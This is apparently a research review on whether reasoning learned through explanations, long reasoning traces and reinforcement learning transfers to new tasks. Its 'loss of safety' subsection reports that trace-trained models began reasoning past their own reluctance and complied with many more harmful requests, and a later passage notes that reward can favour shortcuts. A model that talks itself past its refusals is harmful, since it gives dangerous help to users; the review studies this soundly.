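Researchers then paid more attention to whether the ability to write explanations would transfer. WT5, a Google model from 2020, gave its answer before its explanation. After training on a dataset with explanations, it learned to write them for related datasets that supplied only labels. In work that first appeared in 2021, Yordanov and colleagues trained a model to explain whether one sentence follows from another. This training improved the model's explanations when it worked out what a pronoun refers to and when it spotted statements that defy common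 sense, two tasks for which they had many labels but few explanations. Neither project gave much reason to expect better accuracy on a new task.

### Accuracy on unseen tasks

Shi and colleagues compared explanation training with label-only training on four unseen tasks. For each unseen task, they trained models on every other task in their collection, using separate losses for labels and reasons, and had the models answer the test questions directly. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

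| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | Labels only | Labels and explanations | Gain from adding explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 8.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 1.1 |

Explanations helped in all twelve comparisons, but labels alone produced most of the improvement. Explanations helped larger models less. For the largest model, they added between 0.5 and 2.4 points, and each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be luck.

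Shi and colleagues point out that on two of the unseen tasks, their 7-billion-parameter model, trained with explanations, beat a 72-billion-parameter model that had not trained on their data. On one of those tasks, reading comprehension, the small model also beat the larger one when trained on labels alone, by 80.8 to 80.0. Most of that result therefore comes from fine-tuning on related tasks, with or without explanations.

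Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, tested transfer to new domains by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small language model, to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic. The conversations came from six sources, including chatbot logs, product questions and film scripts. Larger or similar models supplied both the ratings and the explanations. Training on ratings with explanations gave a lower test loss than training on ratings alone in all 18 combinations of source and quality.

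In these 18 comparisons, the training and test conversations came from the same source. The team also trained models on one source and tested them on the others. For naturalness, explanations reduced the error in 27 of the 30 pairings. For instance, when a model trained on film scripts rated product questions, explanations reduced the mean squared error from 0.039 to 0.016. The paper mentions only one of the three exceptions. This is fairly strong evidence of transfer across domains, but the task was the same each time.

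### Whether the content of an explanation matters

Besides giving a reason, an explanation supplies extra tokens for a model to learn from. These may act as regularisation, which is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting its examples too closely. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while models trained with explanations remained stable.

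To test how much the content of the explanations mattered, the team replaced them with random words taken from a dictionary, from all the real explanations, or only from explanations of the same rating. They tested the resulting models on conversations from all six sources and on a set that experts had rated.

Training on real explanations worked best. Training on jumbled words from real explanations still consistently beat training on ratings alone, but on several test sets random dictionary words did about the same as ratings alone or slightly worse. So part of the benefit did not depend on a readable argument.

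Even jumbled, the words can teach a model what raters disliked, for example when "robotic" and "repetitive" appear beside low ratings. Words from explanations of the same rating worked better than words from the whole collection, which fits this idea. In another comparison, explanations of how confident the rater was helped about as much as explanations of the rating itself. The model may have benefited more from learning which features of a conversation were relevant than from learning why they led to a particular rating.

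A stronger teacher is another possible cause. Hunyuan-turbo's explanations could contain knowledge that Shi and colleagues' smaller models lacked, and label-only training would pass on less of it. Shah and colleagues reduce this problem by using ratings from the same teachers in both kinds of training, but a paragraph still conveys more of a teacher's knowledge than one number does. Comparing training on these explanations with training on explanations the student model wrote itself would help separate the effect of the teacher's knowledge from the effect of learning from explanations.

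Explanations can also give away the answer. When Rajani and colleagues supplied human explanations at test time, BERT scored 89.8%, and it scored 84.5% even without seeing the questions. The people who wrote the explanations knew the right answers, and 58% of the explanations contained the answer. Rajani and colleagues present these scores only as an upper limit on what explanations could achieve.

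### When explanations make a model worse

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B separately on 18 datasets, with and without explanations. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the team kept only those that led to the right answer. The model had to write its explanation before its answer in both training and testing.

Training on explanations reduced accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets. On a dataset that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9 points, or by 5 after the team searched for better training settings. Results were similarly mixed with other base models and with explanations from stronger teachers.

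To test whether the extra tokens were responsible, the team took three datasets on which explanations had lowered accuracy and replaced each explanation with a string of blank "thinking" tokens. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training, so the harm came from the content of the explanations, not from their length or the delay before the answer. Blank tokens did not improve on label-only training, unlike the jumbled words in Shah and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that extra tokens alone do not reliably help.

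Zhu and colleagues then examined 100 questions that the model got wrong with explanations and right without them. In 57% the reasoning made no sense, in 18% it missed the point, and in 23% it merely restated the problem. One news item reported that Sun Microsystems had postponed a conference. The model reasoned that a company's plans are a business matter and answered "business", but the dataset's label was "science and technology". This reasoning was sensible but did not match the annotators' convention, which a model can learn from labels alone.

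The team argues that explanations help more with harder tasks. The lower the accuracy after label-only training, the more explanations tended to help, with a correlation of magnitude 0.93. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a low-scoring task has more room to improve and the gain is calculated by subtracting that same score. When the team measured difficulty by the length of LLaMA-2's own explanations, the correlation was 0.71, but with the length of GPT-3.5's explanations it was almost zero. The difference between mathematics and the other tasks is clear, but it is less certain that explanations help more with harder tasks in general.

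### Better explanations on new datasets

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can explain their answers on unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B to give a label and then an explanation. The training examples came from either e-SNLI, which has human-written explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, or e-FEVER, which has machine-written explanations of whether evidence supports a claim. They then tested the models on 19 other datasets covering sentence inference, fact-checking and errors in machine-written summaries.

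The model that predicted labels best was an OLMo-7B trained on 128 e-FEVER examples per label. Its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 63%. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on 15 datasets, equally accurate on two and less accurate on two. A few hundred examples were enough for some success on new data. But the experiment had no models trained only on labels for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the explanations improved accuracy.

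Crowdworkers judged 1,560 explanations from 13 models, covering three of the datasets. The average score was 0.62, where 1 means that the explanation justifies the label and 0 means that it does not. Scores were higher for short image captions and news sentences (0.66) than for summaries of long articles (0.57). The crowdworkers saw only cases where the label was right, so these figures probably overstate the quality of the models' explanations in general.

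Models sometimes gave a correct label with a nonsensical explanation. One model, trained on all of e-SNLI, correctly judged that a text supported the claim that Guns N' Roses is a hard rock band, but explained that "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard". People rated its explanations the lowest of the 13 models they assessed. Across the many models in the study, however, those that labelled more accurately tended to give better explanations, according to an automatic score that agreed moderately with human judgements.

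Shi and colleagues also found that the skill of explaining transferred to new tasks. On tasks that a 7-billion-parameter model had not trained on, annotators rated its explanations about as highly as Hunyuan-turbo's, and above those of a model trained only on the task in question. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned from Hunyuan-turbo's explanations, so its high ratings may come partly from copying their style.

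### Faithfulness and the style of explanation

A convincing explanation can misrepresent what caused a model's answer. For example, a model's explanation for calling a review negative might cite the word "boring" when another word caused that answer. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tried to train models to give more faithful explanations, meaning ones that identify what the prediction depends on.

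They worked with Tulu-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on sentiment, sentence inference and news topics. For each input x, the team measured how much blanking out a word w reduced the probability of the model's own prediction ŷ:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w blanked out)

Each training explanation was based on the word with the largest drop and followed one of three styles. In the attribution style, the model names the word. In the redaction style, it repeats the text with the word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word to change the prediction. The prompt included the model's own prediction, and the loss covered only the explanation. An explanation counted as faithful if making the change it indicated altered the prediction.

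Training made explanations more faithful in most settings. For the larger model on sentiment, the share of faithful explanations rose from 14% to 26% in the attribution style and from 30% to 60% in the counterfactual style. Only the attribution style transferred reliably to unseen tasks. After training on sentiment, the share rose by 7 percentage points on sentence inference and 4 on news topics. Training in one style also often improved faithfulness in another on the same task.

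Accuracy fell sharply on some tasks after attribution training, although Doi and colleagues report no significant loss. The larger model's accuracy dropped from 81% to 65% on sentence inference and from 82% to 60% on news topics. These drops make the gains in faithfulness scores harder to interpret. If training made the predictions less stable, removing a word would change them more often even if the model had become no better at choosing the word. Removing random words from the same inputs would show how much of the gain came from instability.

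### How new the unseen tasks were

Most of these experiments test transfer between closely related tasks. Yang and colleagues' 19 datasets all involve judging, in one form or another, whether a text supports a statement. Shi and colleagues tested their models on ordinary reading comprehension without training them on it, but the training could include reading comprehension that needs common sense, which the team counts as a different task. Zhu and colleagues describe one of their experiments as out-of-distribution, but its training mixtures include the datasets used in the test.

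None of the experiments removed a whole type of reasoning from the training set and then compared explanations with labels. A team could do this by training copies of a model on deductive puzzles with labels, real explanations or jumbled explanations, then testing each copy on an abductive question, such as why the grass is wet. If real explanations gave the best results, their content probably helped with abduction.

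The effect would probably be modest, because explanations of deductive reasoning, like deductive puzzles, give no practice in proposing and comparing causes. If the model already learned to do that in pretraining, a well-chosen explanation might lead it to use the skill, but a few sentences about deduction are unlikely to teach it.

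## Training on long reasoning traces

A one-sentence explanation gives the reason for an answer but does not show how anyone found it. A long reasoning trace also records the search, including failed attempts, corrections and checks. A model that learns to imitate such traces practises more of the work that an unfamiliar problem requires, so one might expect long traces to help more with new tasks than short explanations do.

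### How developers make the traces

Developers usually have a strong model, the teacher, solve a large set of problems. They discard the solutions with wrong final answers and fine-tune another model, the student, to reproduce the rest. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher, Qwen3-32B, attempt each mathematics problem several times and checked the final answers with a program. They kept one correct solution, of up to 16,384 tokens, for each of 20,480 problems.

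For the wet-grass question, a short explanation might be "Rain, because it would wet both the grass and the road." A trace might instead run: "Perhaps the sprinkler was on. But it doesn't reach the road, and the road is wet too. Wait, someone could have washed the road. That needs two separate causes, though, and rain explains both." Unlike the short explanation, the trace shows the student how to propose causes and reject them.

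*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the steps in mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528, which averaged over 200 steps each. About 62% of the steps continued the current line of reasoning, 33% proposed a different one, and only about 5% checked a result or went back to correct something.

### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

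One task in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance with the new values, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made it worse. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar pattern with ordinary mathematics problems. SFT made models better at mathematics but did little for other subjects, and it could damage their general abilities.

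Ren and colleagues reply that these results depend on how the models were trained. Chu and colleagues did not use long traces, and Huan and colleagues trained for a short time. Other studies used poor solutions or weak models.

To test this, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base and several other models that had been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. Each model made eight passes through the 20,480 mathematics traces, with 80 training steps per pass. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy in per cent at different points in training, averaged over three runs.

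| Test | Start | 20 steps | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 48.2 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 40.3 | 46.1 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 65.9 | 68.4 |

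After one pass, the results were similar to those of Huan and colleagues. Mathematics improved greatly, science improved only a little, and the model became worse at following instructions. With more training, all four scores ended higher than they started.

The early dip probably came in part from responses that the model never finished. At the start, its responses to the science questions averaged about 1,000 tokens. By step 20 they averaged 23,300, and the test cut off any response that reached 32,768 tokens, so many must have hit the limit. By the end of training the average had fallen to 9,000 tokens.

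Repeating a small set of examples helped more than a single pass through a larger set. In one comparison, the team trained one copy of the model on 2,500 examples eight times and another on 20,000 examples once, with the same number of training steps. The first scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond and the second 46.8%. If SFT on traces mainly caused memorisation, repetition should have made transfer worse. The team did find clear overfitting, but mainly when they doubled both the learning rate and the number of passes and never lowered the rate during training.

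The dip and recovery also appeared with traces from a different teacher, with programming traces instead of mathematics traces, and in a model from another developer, Granite-4.1-8B. Gemma3-27B also improved, but less steadily.

This shows that SFT does not always transfer poorly, but it does not refute the card-game result, which came from a different kind of training data. The team also tried reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same number of updates, and the resulting model scored lower than the SFT model on all five of their reasoning tests. That comparison did not match total computation, and only the SFT model learned from a larger teacher.

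### What the training data contribute

Ren and colleagues then changed the training data and kept everything else the same. One dataset had the same solutions with the search removed, leaving only the final step-by-step write-up. Another, NuminaMath, had human-written solutions to the same problems. These solutions were often short and sometimes skipped steps.

The last dataset had long traces from Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 26 from 3, 5 and 7, a player might try 5 × 7 − 3 = 32, see that this is too high, and then find 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. Countdown traces contain a lot of trial and error but no mathematics beyond arithmetic. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy in per cent after training on each dataset.

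| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long mathematics traces | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions without the search | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown traces | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The paper gives the starting science score as 44.1% here and 41.8% in its training curves, so differences of two or three points may mean little. The gap between the first two training sets is much larger, since the long traces raised the science score by 19 points and the same solutions without the search raised it by 4. Both sets teach the model the expected answer format, so format cannot explain the gap.

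Training on NuminaMath made the model worse on all four tests, including mathematics. Several earlier studies of SFT used this dataset, so poor results caused by the data could easily have been blamed on the training method.

### Why weaker models gain less

The benefits shrank quickly as models got smaller. Long traces raised Qwen3-8B's science score from 39.7% to 48.5%, but its programming score by only 2 points. Qwen3-1.7B's science score fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the smallest model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its responses still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training. In one, it listed the right candidates early, then repeated that it should check 17, 53 and 71 until it reached the length limit.

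To find what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared how well the trained 14B and 1.7B models predicted the words in 11 training traces. The 14B model's largest advantage was on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction. The small model could follow a calculation fairly well but was much worse at predicting when the teacher would reconsider.

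Model size was not the only factor in how much the training helped. Training on Countdown traces raised Qwen3-14B's mathematics score by 14 points, but raised the larger InternLM2.5-20B's by less than one. InternLM2.5-20B started at 54% and Qwen3-14B at 78%. A model that knows less mathematics may benefit less from a better search method because it has little knowledge to use it on.

### The loss of safety

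Training on mathematics traces also made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave 300 such requests to Qwen3-14B and counted a response as harmful if GPT-4.1 gave it the worst possible score. The share of harmful responses was 20.0% before training, 23.3% after training on solutions without the search, and 53.7% after training on long traces. Both training sets had the same problems and final solutions, so the search seems to have caused most of the increase.

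Before training on long traces, the model often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards it might begin with a warning, reason that the request could be educational, and then comply. A program that looked for such phrases flagged 6% of responses before training and 67% after. Longer responses have more room for these phrases, which may account for some of the increase.

The team suggests that the model had learned to look for ways around obstacles and treated its own reluctance as another obstacle. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it directly. Their models also had no dedicated safety training, so the experiment does not show how much of a finished chatbot's safety training would survive.

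### What carries over from a trace

The base models' pretraining data included programming and science. Qwen3-14B already answered more than 40% of the graduate-level science questions before fine-tuning. Countdown traces contain no science, so the scientific knowledge it used to score 53% afterwards must have come from pretraining. Fine-tuning may therefore have drawn out existing abilities without teaching a new kind of reasoning. The results are good evidence of transfer to subjects outside the fine-tuning data, but weak evidence about reasoning absent from all of a model's training data.

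The traces seem to add a way of using that knowledge. Longer responses alone are not enough, because the 1.7B model wrote at great length and still did badly. The phrases typical of these traces are not enough either. In Qwen3-14B's correct science answers, expressions such as "wait" and "let me recheck" rose from 0.4 to 14.7 per 1,000 tokens in the first 40 steps, but its accuracy was still slightly below its starting level. By the end of training, the rate had fallen to 9.2 and accuracy was much higher. The model apparently learned to copy its teacher's phrasing first and only later learned when rechecking was useful.

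Too much exploration in training traces can do harm. Li and colleagues collected correct traces from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. They trained four models on each teacher's traces and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Every model scored higher on average when trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces, by about 5 percentage points for the three Qwen models and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B.

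The DeepSeek traces had more steps that proposed a new approach (33%, compared with 23% in gpt-oss-120b's traces), and one proposal more often followed another before either was worked out. Models trained on the DeepSeek traces showed the same pattern. When the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace, the models trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces lost more accuracy, which suggests that the DeepSeek traces contained more unproductive steps.

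The team then removed the 10% of DeepSeek traces with the highest share of steps containing words like "perhaps" and "alternatively". In one setting, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 54.9% to 58.5%. Removing the longest 20% of traces lowered it to 48.4%, so the improvement did not come from removing long traces. All five tests were mathematical, so these results show only which traces help with other problems in the same domain.

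Filtering out wrong answers may matter less than developers assume. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, then trained some models only on traces marked right and others only on traces marked wrong. The table gives average percentage scores on four mathematics tests and three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Student | Mathematics: trained on "right" | Mathematics: trained on "wrong" | General: trained on "right" | General: trained on "wrong" |
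|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Models trained on the "wrong" traces did about as well on mathematics and scored 10 to 15 points higher on the general tests. The researchers think varied mistakes keep a model from settling on a few narrow solution patterns.

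However, many of the "wrong" traces may have been right. When the team had Gemini-2.5-Pro classify the errors, it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 in mathematics to a faulty reference answer or a misreading of the model's answer. The paper also does not report matching the two sets problem by problem, so they may differ in difficulty or subject as well as correctness.

A second experiment used MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, as the training data. Gemini attributed only 23% of the errors to marking, and the advantage of wrong traces was much smaller, averaging 2 points on mathematics. The two largest models did slightly worse with wrong traces than with right ones. The experiment gives little reason to prefer wrong traces. The safer conclusion is that a long trace can be useful even if its final answer is wrong, as one might expect if most of its steps are sound. This agrees with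 Liang and colleagues' earlier finding that corrupting some steps did little damage.

### Could a few basic types of reasoning be enough?

If training can draw out general habits of reasoning, a developer may need to teach only a few basic types, and the model can build the rest from them. Betz, Voigt and Richardson tested an early version of this idea in *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on artificial texts that followed three simple patterns of valid argument. The model could then complete arguments with other, more complex patterns. All the patterns were deductive, so the new ones were closer to new combinations of familiar steps than to new types of reasoning.

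Cao and colleagues extended the idea to deduction, induction and abduction, using the symbolic puzzles described earlier. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on each type of reasoning separately and on all three together. Using traces from two teachers and four fine-tuning methods, they produced 64 trained models. The table shows Llama's percentage accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on the stronger teacher's traces.

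| Training puzzles | Deduction test | Induction test | Abduction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 32 | 2 |
| Deduction | 67 | 33 | 8 |
| Induction | 26 | 78 | 2 |
| Abduction | 35 | 28 | 40 |
| All three | 51 | 63 | 45 |

This experiment comes close to testing whether practice at deduction would help a model explain why grass is wet. Deductive training helped only a little, raising the abduction score from 2% to 8%, while abductive training raised it to 40%.

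Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best of the three, because training on it improved abduction in 9 of 16 comparisons and induction in another 9. But eight of the nine improvements in abduction were for Llama, which started at 2% and gained at most 7 points. Qwen3-8B improved in one comparison, from 35% to 48%, and got worse in the other seven. With the stronger teacher, abductive training raised Llama's deduction score by at least 20 points under all four methods, perhaps because solving the abductive puzzles also takes some deduction.

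The team also tested the models on five sets of questions in ordinary language, including detective stories, logic problems and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Their headline gain of 14.60 points came from Llama on WinoWhy, which asks whether a reason given for the answer to a pronoun puzzle is plausible. Training on abductive traces from Qwen3-30B raised Llama's score from 48.6% to 63.2%, while training on the other teacher's traces lowered it to 47.1%. Results on this test varied widely. One version of Qwen3-8B fell from 71% to 20%, so far below chance that it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

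On average, however, training lowered scores on the five everyday tests. The two untrained models averaged 61.9%. Averaged over both models, both teachers and all four methods, the scores were 60.0% after training on deduction, 60.4% on abduction, 60.6% on induction and 61.1% on all three. Of the 64 trained models, 34 scored below the model they started from. The largest gains were 3.8 points for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen3-8B, but with so many models some of that may be luck. Some combinations of model, teacher and method seem to help with everyday questions, but these results don't suggest that training on the basic types of reasoning reliably does so.

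There could still be only a few basic types of reasoning. Deciding whether an old ruling on bicycles should govern electric scooters requires an analogy, but a lawyer could do it in steps. The lawyer might infer that the ruling protects pedestrians from fast vehicles, because that best explains it (abduction). Similar rulings on skateboards and mopeds might suggest a general rule (induction), which would then cover scooters (deduction). A model that had mastered all three types would have the reasoning skills it needs to draw the analogy.

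The model would also have to see that the purpose of the ruling matters and the number of wheels does not, and then use the three types of reasoning in the right order. The experiments on composition suggest that models need practice at combining steps, but each training puzzle from Cao and colleagues targets only one type. They also use only one kind of puzzle for each type. Predicting the next number in a sequence is a small part of induction, and a model could become very good at it without learning to generalise from court rulings.

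## Reinforcement learning and transfer beyond the training domains

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model has to find its own solutions rather than copy a teacher's, as it does when it learns from traces. The card-game experiment suggested that skills learned through RLVR carry over better, but the new game differed only in the values of three cards. Researchers have since tested RLVR on larger changes, such as from mathematics to law, or from one simulated workplace to others.

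### How a reward changes a model

A training step usually goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a question, typically 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. Training changes the model's weights so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

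In GRPO, a widely used version, the size of the change depends on the attempt's advantage:

Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RLVR therefore cannot strengthen a method that the model never tries. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that several of them wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

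GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a successful attempt also strengthens its false starts. But over many attempts, the useful steps gain more. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, explain this using the model's chance of success at each point in an attempt. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of explaining the wet grass correctly. It writes that rain would have wet the road too, which raises its chance to 60%, and then gives the right answer. The reward of 1 is 0.8 more than expected, and the useful sentence accounts for 0.4 of that. Pang and Wang prove that, with large groups of attempts, GRPO on average credits each token in proportion to how much it raises the chance of success.

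One reason to expect RLVR to favour general methods is that a method that works on thousands of training problems earns more credit than a trick that works on only one. But the reward depends only on success on the training problems, so a shortcut that works on all of them earns as much credit as a valid method. Which kind of method the model learns depends on the training problems and on what the model tries first.

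### Comparing 18 models with their earlier versions

Hu and colleagues first studied 18 models that other developers had already trained, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, whose developers had disclosed the data for reinforcement learning. They used 16 benchmarks to compare each model with the one it started from. Four benchmarks were in mathematics, seven in programming and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

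They combined the benchmarks in a domain by weighting each one by its size:

Δ = Σ N·R·(A_after − A_before) / Σ N·R

N is the number of questions in a benchmark, R is the number of times the team ran it, and A is the model's accuracy. Large benchmarks carry the most weight in this average. If accuracy rises by 1 point on a benchmark with 900 questions and falls by 10 points on one with 100, the pooled change is −0.1 points.

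To test for significance, the team calculated an odds ratio:

θ = Σ N·R·A_after·(1 − A_before) / Σ N·R·A_before·(1 − A_after)

If accuracy on a single benchmark rises from 50% to 60%, the odds ratio is (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no change. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares scores only within each benchmark and gives the probability of a ratio at least that far from 1 if training had no effect.

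On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 percentage points of accuracy in-domain and lost 3.19 points out-of-domain. Twelve of them lost accuracy out-of-domain. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, trained on mathematics, gained 5.4 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on mathematics and code, gained 7.0 points in those domains but lost 26.4 elsewhere.

The averages are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The tests show whether a model's result would probably hold for more questions like those in the benchmarks. With enough questions, even a tiny difference is significant, as was a fall of 0.47 points in one of the team's own training runs. But the tests don't account for differences between the 18 models, whose out-of-domain changes range from −28 to +24 points. If each model counts as one observation, both averages have a standard error of about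 3 points, so neither is clearly different from zero. The gap between them is 6.1 points, with a standard error of about 4. Five of the 18 models also share a starting point, which makes them less independent.

Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Skywork's accuracy on the table benchmark fell from 64% to 7%. Guessing "true" or "false" would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the marking program could read. Absolute_Zero_Reasoner-Coder-7b rose from 0.5% to 77% on a set of simple programming problems. Its starting model was made for programming, so the low initial score was presumably also due to formatting. Absolute_Zero_Reasoner-Coder-7b has the largest in-domain gain of the 18 models, at 30 points, and the paper gives its out-of-domain loss as 23 points in one table and 39 in another.

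### Training on one domain at a time

The 18 models also differ in their data, training methods and starting points. To isolate the effect of the training domain, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from long reasoning traces. Each copy made one pass through 40,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive subjects), with the same GRPO settings. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, calculated here from the paper's scores as a simple average over each domain's benchmarks.

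| Trained on | Mathematics tests | Programming tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Programming | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that RLVR transfers between "structured" domains, more strongly from mathematics to programming than the reverse, but not from structured to "unstructured" domains. Training on unstructured problems improved performance in mathematics but not on other unstructured problems. They suggest that unstructured reasoning already includes the main elements of structured reasoning, while unstructured tasks have too little in common for training on one to improve performance on another.

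The evidence for this pattern is weak. On the pooled measure, the mathematics-trained model gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere, both significant changes. Yet it improved on 8 of the 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, and its simple average over those 12 rose by 0.5 points. Its largest fall by far was on the finance benchmark, from 52.0% to 44.7%, and that benchmark must weigh heavily in the pooled figure. All three models, including the one trained on knowledge, lost between 5 and 11 points on it, so the fall in finance is weak evidence about whether mathematics training transfers.

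The knowledge-trained model's average reward rose by 71% during training, so it learned to answer its training questions. Yet it then did worse on the knowledge benchmarks, which suggests that the training and test questions had little in common beyond the name of the domain.

When the team repeated the mathematics training with a different algorithm, the model gained 4.0 points in-domain and lost 1.3 out-of-domain. When they used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the starting model, it gained 6.5 points in-domain and 1.4 out-of-domain, and the out-of-domain gain was also significant. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains stayed at about 5 points, but a gap does not rule out some transfer.

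Longer training did not close the gap. After 100 steps, the original model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, or two passes through the data, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. It showed no recovery like the one Ren and colleagues saw in supervised fine-tuning on long traces. However, scores vary a lot between runs. Two mathematics-trained models in the paper scored 87% and 73% on the same 500 problems after one pass through the data. That difference is larger than any average gain in the table.

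To check that their domains differ in reasoning, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark problems and had another model label each step by type, such as planning, setting up, calculating or checking. They then compared the mix of steps between domains, with zero meaning identical. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge. This is evidence that programming and knowledge differ in reasoning, but mathematics is not much further from knowledge than from programming. The labels also don't distinguish deduction from abduction or analogy. A lawyer applying a clear statute and one arguing from an old case could produce the same mix of steps. The experiment therefore shows that transfer between subjects is uneven in small models, but not how much of the unevenness comes from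 the type of reasoning.

### When a model abandons a method that works

Pang and Wang studied transfer with problems whose solution methods are easier to tell apart. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, then asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. Like the question about wet grass, this task requires working back from an effect to possible causes, but a program can check every answer.

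One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, and the last digit with the difference between it and the first. If the output is 22, a model can reason that the two input digits must differ by 2, which gives answers such as 20, 31 and 42. Or it can enumerate, trying 00, 01, 02 and so on until one works. Enumeration is feasible with two digits, but a ten-digit string has ten billion possibilities.

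The team trained the model with RLVR on 18 functions and tested it on others. On new functions with outputs of the trained length, it solved about 90% of the problems and used derivation in 85% of its solutions. Four harder tests kept the same format but asked for more answers, used longer outputs, did both, or used functions that changed the input's length. The model stayed above 80% when only the number of answers increased. On the other three tests, it used derivation less than half the time, and its accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%. In most of its failures, it guessed in a long loop until it reached the token limit.

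When the problems got harder, the model failed to choose derivation, a method it had learned and used successfully on new functions. It therefore did not lack the skill, and it was not cheating, because the solutions in training were valid. Before the model had written any reasoning, the team could find signs in its internal state of which method it would use, so it may have made the choice without analysing the function.

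The remedy was to make half of the training problems use functions where each output has exactly one input, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. These problems look less like the tests, which ask for several answers. But a random guess at an n-digit input has only a 1 in 10ⁿ chance of being right, so enumeration almost never earns a reward. Deriving the input from the output does earn rewards, so training strengthens that method.

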